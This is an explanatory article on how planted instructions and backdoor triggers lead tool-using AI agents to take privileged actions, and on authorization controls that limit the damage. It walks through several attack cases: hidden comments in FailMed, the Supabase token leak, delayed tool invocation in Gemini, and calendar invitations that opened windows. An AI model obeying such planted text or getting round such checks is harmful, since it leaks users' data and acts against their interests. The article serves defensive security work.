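# Hidden Triggers That Make Language Models Run Privileged Commands, and the Controls That Limit the Damage

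## How a language model comes to run commands, and where permission is checked

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. On its own it can describe deleting a customer record but cannot delete one. Companies connect models to databases, command shells, mailboxes and workflow systems so that they can take such actions. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, receives the request, runs the function and returns the result. A model and a harness working in this loop are called an agent.

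Some actions an agent can take are privileged, meaning that only certain people or programs are allowed to take them, such as creating an administrator account or reading the salary database. Once a model's text can lead to such an action, anyone who can influence the text may be able to cause the action, including people who could not take it themselves. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document, impersonate someone else, or train the model to misbehave only when it encounters a trigger, such as a word, a date, or the presence of a certain tool. The amount of harm depends largely on which permissions the agent has and on whether and where other software checks them.

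### The path of one tool call

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses a worked example in which an employee asks a company's assistant to summarize the week's meetings. It is a good example because nothing about the request looks dangerous.

The harness sends the employee's sentence to the model with a list of the available tools, including each tool's name, description and arguments. The model answers with a tool call containing the name of the calendar tool and the dates. Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic. The harness uses the arguments in the tool call to send a request to the calendar service. It includes a credential, such as a key or a token, that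 the employee's company stored when it set up the agent. The credential doesn't need to appear in the model's text. The calendar service accepts the credential and returns the meetings, which the harness adds to the conversation. The model then writes either the summary or another tool call, which the harness handles the same way.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide to the same loop, advises developers not to make the model fill in values that their own software already has. For example, if a customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should not ask the model for an order number, and the developer's code should supply it instead. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents text that misleads the model from changing which order gets the refund.

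Some tools run outside the company's own machines. Anthropic runs several itself, including web search and code execution, and its customers usually receive the results after the calls have finished, so they have little chance to inspect each call beforehand. Other tools come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for servers to offer tools to any compatible application. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

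### Where a check can sit

Surapani and colleagues distinguish at least six places where software could stop the request between the employee's sentence and the service that acts on it. These places differ in what information is available and in how easily a call can bypass the check.

| Where the check sits | Information available there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls can take another route |
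| In the harness's main loop | The task, earlier steps, any sub-agents | Works only within one framework |
| Around a single tool | That tool's arguments, such as an email's recipient | Blind to hidden side effects |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | The object, the operation, the details in the token | Often no knowledge of the task |
| In the operating system or a sandbox | Files, network connections, processes | Cannot judge whether an email or a payment suits the task |
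| In the service that acts | The resource and the operation | Often only the credential holder's identity |

A permission check near the service has stronger control than one near the model, but much less context.

The calendar example shows why it matters where permission is checked. Suppose one invitation contains a sentence asking for the employee's salary details to be sent to an outside address, and the model proposes a lookup in the personnel system and then an email. A check around the email tool could block outside recipients, but could not distinguish this email from one the employee wanted. A gateway in front of the mail service would have only a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to refuse all outside mail or let this message through. If the harness records provenance, meaning where each value came from, a check there can refuse the email because the employee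 asked only for a calendar summary and the address came from an invitation. But that check does nothing if a sub-agent reaches the mail tool by another path, and then only the mail service itself can refuse. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks. Their trace is a constructed example and measures nothing, but its reasoning is easy to verify step by step. Neither the harness nor the mail service has to recognize the invitation's text as malicious to refuse the email.

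People can serve as a check too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the inputs before sending them. It does require servers to implement access controls, but the protocol's own authorization scheme is optional, and MCP servers that run locally take their credentials from the surrounding environment instead. Surapani and colleagues point out that a bare "allow this action?" prompt does not show the person what authority they are lending. They propose that the prompt show the operation, the data, the recipient and the sources that led to the request.

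### What a valid credential settles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a party access to certain information. For agents, authorization also has to cover whether the party may perform a particular action on a particular object.

When the calendar service accepts the assistant's credential, it authenticates the assistant, which establishes little more than who holds the credential. A plain key establishes even less, because the service can't distinguish the company's agent from a thief with a copy of the key. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to an account on another, attaches scopes to its tokens to limit what the holder may do. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending email doesn't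 specify the recipient, the task or the person who asked.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a managed platform for running agents, has fairly strict checks. Every call passes through Amazon's permission system, which can limit the agent to named actions and resources. But the system evaluates the agent's own role and doesn't consider which human made the request. This gap is common. In a 2026 industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which the same review cites, only 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

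So a valid credential does not settle whether the action was allowed. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for all employee salaries. The user has no right to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. Write $R$ for the set of pairs (party, resource) in which the party may use the resource. The failure occurs when

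$$(\text{user}, \text{database}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{database}) \in R,$$

and the agent goes ahead on the strength of its own permission. The cure is to test the request against the user's permissions.

The credential also doesn't show whether anyone wanted the action, and neither do the user's permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of permissions in systems of several agents, describes such cases: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The employee with the calendar may be entitled to look up their own salary and to send email, so a check against the employee's permissions would pass both calls. But the employee asked only for a summary, and the instructions for both calls came from somebody else's invitation.

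### Hardy's compiler

Both problems are older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in its own system directory, so the engineers gave it a "home files license", a permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

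The operating system did check permission, and nobody broke in. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm. The loss required two conditions. First, the file name carried no permission with it, so a user could supply the name of a file that the user had no right to change. Second, the compiler used its own permission silently. It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its license, with no way to indicate which applied to a given file. Security researchers have since used Hardy's title, "The Confused Deputy", for the general case of a program with legitimate authority that someone leads into using that authority for a party who lacks it.

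Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none of them works well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in the system directory, but someone with rightful access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers granted the license. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. They later added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

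His own answer is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. The MCP specification uses the same distinction in its advice to tool builders. An identifier that a server issues, such as one for a shopping basket, is "a name, not a capability". A server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorization against the identifier every time the model sends it back.

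### Why a language model is prone to the same failure

An agent meets Hardy's two conditions almost by default. The arguments in a tool call are names in text, such as an email address or a file path, and carry no permission. The harness attaches the agent's stored credential to the call without recording on whose behalf the call is made. The problem is harder for an agent than it was for Tymshare's compiler, which kept the user's file name separate from its own instructions. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every document and tool result as one run of text.

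Prompt injection exploits this. Someone places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains why the NCSC expects the problem to last. Its author, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, says other security professionals often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which text from, say, a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command. David C argues that current models allow no such fix because they do not distinguish between data and instructions internally. They only predict the next token,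 or small piece of text, from the text so far. In his example, a job applicant hides in a CV an instruction to approve it for interview. The recruiter's software supplies the CV as data to score, but nothing inside the model guarantees that the model will treat it only as data.

Developers can still make attacks less likely to succeed by screening incoming text, marking which parts of a prompt are data, or training models to give the user's instructions priority. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one, and is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Surapani and colleagues add that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for text quality but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a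 2 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair the classical kind, as Hardy did with capabilities, but prompt injection may never have a full remedy. He advises developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. They should assume that anyone who can inject text might be able to use every tool the agent has, and should constrain the agent's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that gives the same answer whatever the model writes. A language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also passes on a rule from a social media discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges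 should drop to those of that party. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools while it does so. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

The NCSC's argument is about the model itself and leaves open what engineers can build around it. CaMeL, a research design that Surapani and colleagues review, puts the missing boundary outside the model. It derives the sequence of steps from the user's request and runs it in a separate interpreter, so untrusted text cannot change the steps even if it influences the model. This is consistent with the position of David C, who recommends research on such designs.

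### Three ways in, and what "bypassing" means in each

People use "bypassing authorization" loosely for different kinds of attack, which may work through the text a model reads, the identity attached to a request, or the model's weights.

An attacker who works through text usually doesn't have to defeat any check. Either nothing checks the tool call before it runs, or the call passes the check because the agent itself has permission. Surapani and colleagues sketch how this can happen across two agents. A user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent in charge hands that request to a finance agent without passing along the restriction that the task was read-only. Every authentication along the way succeeds, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

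When identity is the problem, the permission check works as designed but relies on false information about who is making the request. The software wrongly identifies the requester as an administrator, then allows what an administrator may do. A stolen credential has much the same effect. *Delegation Without Trust* includes among its threats an attacker who copies a token from an agent or a tool and reuses it from elsewhere, which works whenever possession of the token is enough. The model need not misbehave, because the request it receives looks like an ordinary one from someone entitled to make it.

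A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into the weights and that appears only when its trigger is present. The model otherwise behaves normally, so routine testing can easily miss the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model writes a tool call that nobody requested, the harness attaches the usual credential, and the call passes any check that considers only the agent's permissions. A filter for injected instructions can't catch this, because the instruction is not in the text. The provenance check from the calendar example might find only trusted sources behind the call, and would then have to refuse it solely because the task did not require the action. Surapani and colleagues largely exclude tampering with weights and training from their threat model, but their working assumption still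 applies to it. They treat a model's output as something for an authorization check to examine, never as the decision itself.

### Least privilege and the rule that every access be checked

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them bear directly on agents. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They justified it chiefly as a limit on the damage from an accident or error, but it limits damage whatever the cause. An agent influenced by a planted instruction or a backdoor can do only what its permissions allow. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much an attacker could reach or harm once they influence the agent.

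Least privilege is hard to apply to agents. They are useful largely because they can handle tasks that nobody foresaw, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Surapani and colleagues would apply the principle to the choice of tools, each step's use of a tool, the tool's arguments, the amount of data returned to the model, and any authority a sub-agent inherits. Researchers have begun to measure the effect of such limits, for example with PRISM, which restricts an agent to the tools its task needs.

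The other principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which an agent's shared credential does not provide. They also say designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since authority may have changed in the meantime. An agent may take fifty steps on one task, and a call that was proper at the first step may be improper at the last. Repeated approval prompts do not easily solve this, because people who tire of them tend to grant a broad "remember my approval". Separate authorization applies the principle with software outside the model, and the model's output cannot overrule that software's decision. ToolFence and AgentCap are experimental designs of this kind.

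Even a check on every call can miss what the calls do in combination. An agent may have permission to read a sensitive file and to send email, and a check that considers each call alone will allow both, even if the agent is emailing the file's contents. Software that tracks how information moves between tools can catch simple cases like this one. It is harder to stop an agent from combining information from many permitted sources to work out something that no single source disclosed. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the literature they reviewed that limits the information an agent accumulates to what its task requires.

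## A medical assistant that fetched other patients' records

In January 2026, Lucas Laise of the security company Quarkslab published a demonstration of the confused deputy that is small enough to follow line by line. Laise used a coding agent to build FailMed AI, a mock website where patients can log in, view their medical information and chat with an assistant that explains diagnoses. The assistant has a tool that takes a patient's ID number and returns that patient's medical history.

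The logged-in user is John Doe, patient 1. At first the model's instructions described the tool but didn't limit whose records it could fetch. John asked for patient 2's history and got it. Laise then added a sentence to the instructions limiting the model to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But John could also give the assistant a web page to read. Laise gave it a page about a diabetes study, with a comment in the page's code that a browser would not display. The comment presented patient 2's history as something the study required, and the assistant printed patient 2's data.

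### Following the wrong number through the system

When John logs in, the server opens a session that ties his browser to his user ID, 1. The chat function rejects anyone without a session, so authentication works.

John sends the page. The harness gives the model its instructions, John's message and the page's contents, including the hidden comment. The model responds with a tool call containing the patient ID "2". The call is well formed because the tool's description requires an ID number. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on how agents disclose data through tool calls, distinguishes syntactic validity (the call fits the tool's format) from semantic authorization (the operation and the information are permissible for this task, purpose and destination). Software can check the format using the tool's description alone, but it can't check authorization that way because the description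 contains no information about John.

The tool passes the 2 to the database, which looks for the row with that ID. The application opened the database connection, and the query doesn't identify who is asking, so it returns the record of any patient who exists. The model receives Mary's record and prints it for John. The session held John's ID, 1, but no code compared it with the 2.

### The same request with a check in the tool

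Quarkslab's fix is to make that comparison inside the tool. In pseudocode:

```
function medical_history(requested_id):
    user_id = session.user_id      # set at login, not by the model
    if to_number(requested_id) != user_id:
        return "access denied"
    return database.fetch(user_id)
```

Suppose John sends the same page again. The hidden comment again leads the model to write the call with "2". This time the tool reads 1 from the session, finds that the numbers differ, and returns a refusal without querying the database. Laise tested the fix with the original, weaker instructions, so the added sentence did not affect the result.

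| Instructions to the model | Where the request came from | Check in the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on patients | John's message | No | Mary's data disclosed |
| Logged-in patient only | John's message | No | Refused |
| Logged-in patient only | Hidden comment in a file | No | Mary's data disclosed |
| No limit on patients | Hidden comment in a file | Yes | Refused |

These are single demonstrations without success rates, so they can't show how often the stricter instructions would hold. The fix doesn't need a rate. Write $u$ for the ID in the session and $r$ for the ID in the tool call. The tool returns

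$$f(r,u)=\begin{cases}\text{record}(u) & \text{if } r=u\\ \text{refusal} & \text{if } r\neq u\end{cases}$$

The model chooses $r$ and has no influence on $u$. Even an attacker who could dictate the model's output word for word would get John's record or a refusal, because no value of $r$ returns Mary's. This protection covers only this tool. If the assistant also had a tool for running any database query, the attacker would use that instead. Hidden text can also still influence the model, so a hidden comment could lead it to explain John's diagnosis wrongly.

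Laise also gives a shorter version, in which the tool takes no patient ID and always fetches the record of whoever is logged in. This follows the same reasoning as OpenAI's advice about the order number in a refund. It suits a site where each user has exactly one record. A doctor, or a parent with two children, must be able to name a patient, and then the tool must check whether the person in the session may see that patient's record. In the longer version, the model supplies the ID as text, and in Python the text "1" doesn't equal the number 1. A developer who forgets the conversion therefore locks John out of his own history, but the error doesn't expose anyone else's.

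The demonstration used an old model, a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists its retirement date as April 20, 2026. A current model might well ignore such a crude comment, but a better model would only reduce how often a request for Mary's record reaches the tool. The unrepaired tool would still grant every such request. According to a note in Laise's code, any model could take Haiku's place.

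### Why a stricter instruction is not an authorization check

The added sentence stopped the direct request, but a better sentence might not have stopped the hidden comment, because the sentence and the comment both reach the model as text in the same prompt. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, distinguishes an access rule in the system message, which is one more part of the model's input, from a rule that software enforces, which changes which actions are possible.

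*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well instructions keep a model from choosing forbidden tools. It used 507 tools and 200 tasks that tempted a model to pick a tool outside its role. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. Without any guidance, the three models tested chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of tasks. When the instructions listed every permitted tool and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a proxy, a program between the model and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, the rate was necessarily zero.

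These percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool, so they could not decline, and two of the three models are small. More importantly, the rates without the instruction poorly predicted the rates with it. Qwen strayed least before Uppala added the list and most afterwards. Developers can't tell from the wording of such an instruction how well a given model will follow it.

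Uppala's proxy would not have protected Mary, however. It controls which tools an agent can use, and FailMed's assistant needs the medical history tool to do its job. The error was in the argument it passed to that tool. Oso, which sells authorization software, makes the same point about expense reports in *Why LLM Authorization is Hard*. Whether an employee may delete a particular report depends on who filed it and on the company's rules, and Oso argues that only the application has this information readily available.

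### When the application gets the identity wrong

The comparison in FailMed's tool is only as reliable as the number in the session. Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes a real chat application where such a number was the weak point. Praetorian, a security testing company, calls the application InternalAssistant and doesn't name its owner. The developers scanned incoming text for attacks and instructed the model to protect sensitive information. But each request also carried an account number, and the numbers were sequential.

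Praetorian's testers tried every account number from 1 to 57 and asked for a summary of past conversations. They sent the same prompt five times for each account to allow for variation in the model's answers. The application returned summaries of many other users' conversations, some with names in them. The assistant declined direct requests for the history, but the testers got around this by asking for an analysis of the conversations.

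In FailMed, the model wrote the wrong ID, whereas here the testers supplied it themselves, outside the conversation, and the application accepted it as their identity. The model then did roughly what its developers wanted, which was to discuss a user's history with that user. Praetorian concludes that no amount of prompt injection testing would have revealed the flaw unless testers also examined how the application and model fit together. This seems right, because someone who tested the model alone could try thousands of phrasings under their own account number and would only get their own conversations back.

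An incident at Meta in 2026 involved the same kind of omission on a much larger scale. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted tool that could email password reset links to people locked out of their Instagram accounts. The system failed to check that the address a user gave matched the one on the account, so it sent links to strangers. Anyone who received a link could take over the account unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Gizmodo reported that Meta's filing in Maine listed 20,225 affected people, and that the breach began on April 17 and went undiscovered until May 31. News reports described hackers tricking a chatbot, while Meta's letter says the AI tool worked as intended and attributes the failure to a bug in separate code. Both descriptions can be true, because comparing the two email addresses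 in ordinary code would have stopped the reset whatever the hackers told the chatbot.

### The Supabase support ticket

A tool that looks up one patient at a time limits how much data a mistake can expose. Developers often give agents much broader access, such as a connection that can run any query on a whole database. In mid-2025, a team at General Analysis demonstrated the danger with Supabase, a database service whose MCP server lets an agent query a developer's database.

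The programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarized a scenario in which an attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer then asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The database has row-level security, rules that determine which rows each account may read or change, but the agent connects through the service role, an account exempt from those rules. After reading the ticket, the agent reads a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, and writes the contents into the ticket as a new message. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

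Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported such a leak and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. It also conceded that the agent in the demonstration had operated at a higher privilege. This concession matters more here because the row-level security rules, though in force, didn't apply to the account the agent was using.

Supabase had already tried the equivalent of FailMed's added sentence. It wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase said these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". A read-only mode does more against this attack, because the agent can no longer write the tokens into the ticket. Willison still considered the remaining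 risk enormous, since a read-only agent can read everything and may have another way to send it out. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data.

### A shared account or the user's own permissions

Neither FailMed's database nor Supabase's could distinguish who had caused a query, because each received all its queries from one powerful account. Developers call this a service account, and it is convenient because they can set it up once for all users. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists this use of a shared account as a common mistake. Its example is a tool that is meant to read the current user's documents but connects through an account that can open everyone's.

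With a shared account, the database checks only whether the assistant may read a record, and it always may. Only checks in the tools can then stop John from reading Mary's record, and a developer who forgets one exposes every patient. The tool can instead run under John's own permissions, for example with a limited token that he grants through OAuth. The database or document store then applies the rules it already has for John, so the request for Mary's record fails even if the tool's author forgets the check. OWASP recommends this arrangement, and recommends that the systems behind the tools make the authorization decision rather than the model. FailMed could not have done this without changing its database, because SQLite has no user accounts, so the check had to go in the tool.

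In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to examine 6,137 MCP servers. In 2,846 of them, or 46.4 percent, authorization was missing, or the server stored it once and reused it for later calls. When a server reuses authorization, one person's approval can cover a call that somebody else makes. The systems behind the server can't detect this, because they receive only the server's identity. The figure counts insecure designs, and an attacker would still need some way to reach each server. The researchers also examined 87 popular projects separately and found authentication flaws in eight that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

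Using each person's own permissions also has difficulties. Oso gives the example of an employee who asks a chatbot to archive the previous month's expense reports on the 15th of every month. When the job runs, the employee may not be at work, or may no longer have permission to archive anything. The developer could create an account for the job with only the permissions it needs, but someone would have to work them out from a one-sentence chat request.

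David C passes on a rule that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This rule fits the Supabase leak better than Oso's suggestion that an agent with its user's permissions would have avoided it. The text came from a customer, who had no right to the tokens. The user was a developer, who may well have been entitled to read the token table, and in that case an agent with the same permissions could have read it too.

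### Harmful actions that the user is entitled to take

The developer's case shows that a check on the user's identity can't stop a hidden instruction that asks only for what the user is allowed to do. The hidden comment in John's web page could have asked for John's own history and, if the assistant could send email, for a copy to go to an outside address. The ID in the tool call, "1", would match the ID in John's session, so the tool would correctly return the record. If John is allowed to send email, the email call would pass the check too.

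*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that researchers at Tenable, a security company, built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio with invented customers. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent fetched all three, including the customers' credit card details. This is the same failure as in FailMed, and checking each reservation's owner against the logged-in customer would fix it. The agent also changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0 when the researchers asked. An identity check would not have prevented that, because customers were allowed to edit their own bookings and that permission covered the price field. Tenable recommends restricting which fields the agent can change.

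Such actions are also hard to trace. Bishop Fox, another security company, points out that when an agent follows an attacker's instructions with its user's privileges, every log entry carries the user's name.

Oso describes what a complete check would need. For any request, the agent's effective permissions should be the overlap of three sets:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

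When an employee asks an agent to summarize company policies, the agent should get read-only access, and only to the policy documents that the employee may see. FailMed's repaired tool enforces the user's permissions. Limiting access to what the task needs is much harder, because software has to work out what the task is. *The Claws in Plain Sight* proposes a monitor that examines the purpose, destination and individual fields of each call before it runs, and ToolFence and AgentCap also check where a call's arguments came from. But the request may be unclear. In another of Oso's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up" closed expenses more than 30 days old, which could mean archiving or deleting them, and the user may have permission to do both.

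## Google Gemini: planted instructions that wait for the user's next message

The hidden comment in FailMed's web page took effect in the same turn in which the assistant read it. An obvious defense is to withhold an assistant's sensitive tools while it handles a stranger's text. Google's Gemini appears to have had such a safeguard by November 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested it under its earlier name, Bard. *Google Gemini*, a 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the safeguard and a way around it. The safeguard covered only the turn in which Gemini read the stranger's text, so a planted instruction could take effect in the next one.

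### A safeguard that lasted one turn

At that time, Gemini reached other services through tools Google called extensions. When Rehberger had Gemini analyze content containing planted instructions, the instructions could trigger the extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace extension, which opened the user's email and documents. Rehberger inferred that Gemini would not use certain tools in a turn that brought untrusted content into the conversation. A turn is one message from the user and everything the assistant does to answer it.

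If the safeguard worked that way, it had an advantage over a filter that checks wording. An attacker would gain nothing by rephrasing an instruction, because the safeguard depended on where the content came from.

Rehberger then wrote an email that told Gemini to act on the user's next request instead of the current one. He asked Gemini to retrieve the email. When he sent another message, Gemini searched his Google Drive for a document about cats and printed its text, though he had asked for neither. He calls this technique delayed tool invocation.

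The safeguard blocks sensitive tools in any turn where the assistant reads untrusted content. In the demonstration, Gemini read the attacker's email in the first turn and no new untrusted content in the second, so it could use the Workspace extension in the second turn. But a chat model receives the earlier conversation again with every new message, so the email was still part of its input. The delay also made the tool call look like something the user had requested, because it came directly after the user's message. That message acted as a trigger, which the attacker had set up through text in the conversation rather than by training it into the model's weights.

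The harm was small because the document's text appeared only in the user's own chat. Google had already blocked one way of sending data out, in which Gemini's reply loaded an image from an address containing the stolen data. Rehberger reported the technique to Google in November 2023, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to send data out, or if Google added an extension that could write data as well as read it.

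### From reading a document to changing the assistant's memory

Google later gave Gemini a long-term memory, at first only for paying subscribers. It stores facts about the user and uses them in later conversations. In February 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* showed that Rehberger's technique also worked on the memory tool.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein with planted instructions at the top and asked for a summary. Gemini wrote an ordinary summary. As the instructions required, it also included a condition under which it would save false facts about the user, and it ended by asking whether he wanted to learn more. He answered yes, and Gemini saved the false facts, including that he was 102 years old. An attentive user could have noticed the condition in the summary. Gemini's interface also displays a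 notice, with a link to the saved information, whenever it uses the memory tool.

The permission checks that would have protected the patients in FailMed don't help here, because the user is logged in, is allowed to change what Gemini remembers about him, and has just said yes. He was agreeing to hear more about Einstein, but nothing tied his "yes" to a particular action.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant, since a false memory may influence later answers. Google's rating is understandable, because the user has to open a malicious document, continue the conversation and then overlook the notice. But this attack lasts longer than the one demonstrated in 2024, when the user could get rid of the planted instruction by starting a new chat. A false memory persists in new chats, including ones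 in which Gemini has read nothing from a stranger.

Rehberger recommends that once untrusted data is in a chat, every sensitive tool should require the user's confirmation. In the notation above, the condition for asking changes from $u_t = 1$ to

$$\max_{s \le t} u_s = 1,$$

so the check applies from the first untrusted item to the end of the conversation. This would have interrupted both of his demonstrations. It would also interrupt a great deal of ordinary use, because an assistant that reads email has strangers' text in most of its conversations. And it still doesn't cover a new conversation that starts with a false memory, unless the memory carries a label showing where it came from.

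### Calendar invitations that opened windows

By 2025 Gemini could do much more than retrieve documents. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what an attacker could achieve by sending someone a calendar invitation, email or shared document. They used only their own accounts and reported their findings to Google in February 2025, about six months before publishing them.

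By then, Gemini had a stricter design than the one Rehberger first tested. A central model, the orchestrator, talks to the user and plans the work. It hands tasks to specialized agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent's working context stays private. This should prevent an instruction in a calendar entry from reaching the agent that controls the home's windows. But the calendar agent has to return its results, including event titles, to the orchestrator.

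In one demonstration, the attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains an instruction. The user asks Gemini about the week's events. The orchestrator starts only the calendar agent, receives the list of events and reads it out. The user then thanks Gemini. The orchestrator still has the title in its context, and it starts the home agent, which opens the windows of the user's apartment. The same sequence turned on a boiler and the lights. On Android phones it also launched other applications, and in one case the phone joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video of the user.

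The attacker needs the victim's email address and an invitation that appears in the victim's calendar. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone or only from known senders. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people keep the default, and that the stricter setting does not protect against a spouse, a colleague or a former friend.

The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each.

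| Threat class | What the planted text affects | Scenarios and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini's answers in one conversation | Abusive language (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini's answers in later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
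| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Other applications on the phone | Video streaming (critical), leaking emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical), leaking meetings (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

The paper slightly overstates its results when it describes all 14 as demonstrated, because it takes the disinformation case from Rehberger's work on memory and presents phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks the researchers did carry out.

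### How the researchers scored the risks

They adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. For each threat, they rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage on a scale from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four as the impact score. They rated opening the windows as critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident at home, and one step lower for safety, which includes the chance of a burglary.

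The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks. By the paper's criteria, the window attack scores 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for the window of opportunity, 2 for the knowledge required, 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user has to do:

$$L = \frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

A likelihood score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into the final rating. Every scenario except phishing was rated very likely, so the scenarios differ almost entirely in impact.

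Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list puts 10 of 14 in that range, which is 71 percent. The paper's summary table has separate rows for the Zoom attack by invitation and by email, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, or 73 percent. This discrepancy is minor. More importantly, none of the six factors measures how often Gemini followed a planted instruction, so "very likely" here means that an attack takes few resources and is easy to try.

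The researchers then estimated the risk that would remain if Google deployed five controls together:

- keeping each agent's context separate from the others
- limiting how many agents or tools can run in succession without confirmation
- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules, for example for offensive words
- requiring confirmation, or refusing, when an action follows the use of outside data
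- running the request with and without the outside data, and asking the user if the results differ

An attacker would then need expertise in AI, powerful computers, months of preparation and knowledge of how the controls work. This reduces the likelihood to

$$L = \frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17,$$

which counts as "unlikely". Six threats fall to medium, four to low and four to very low.

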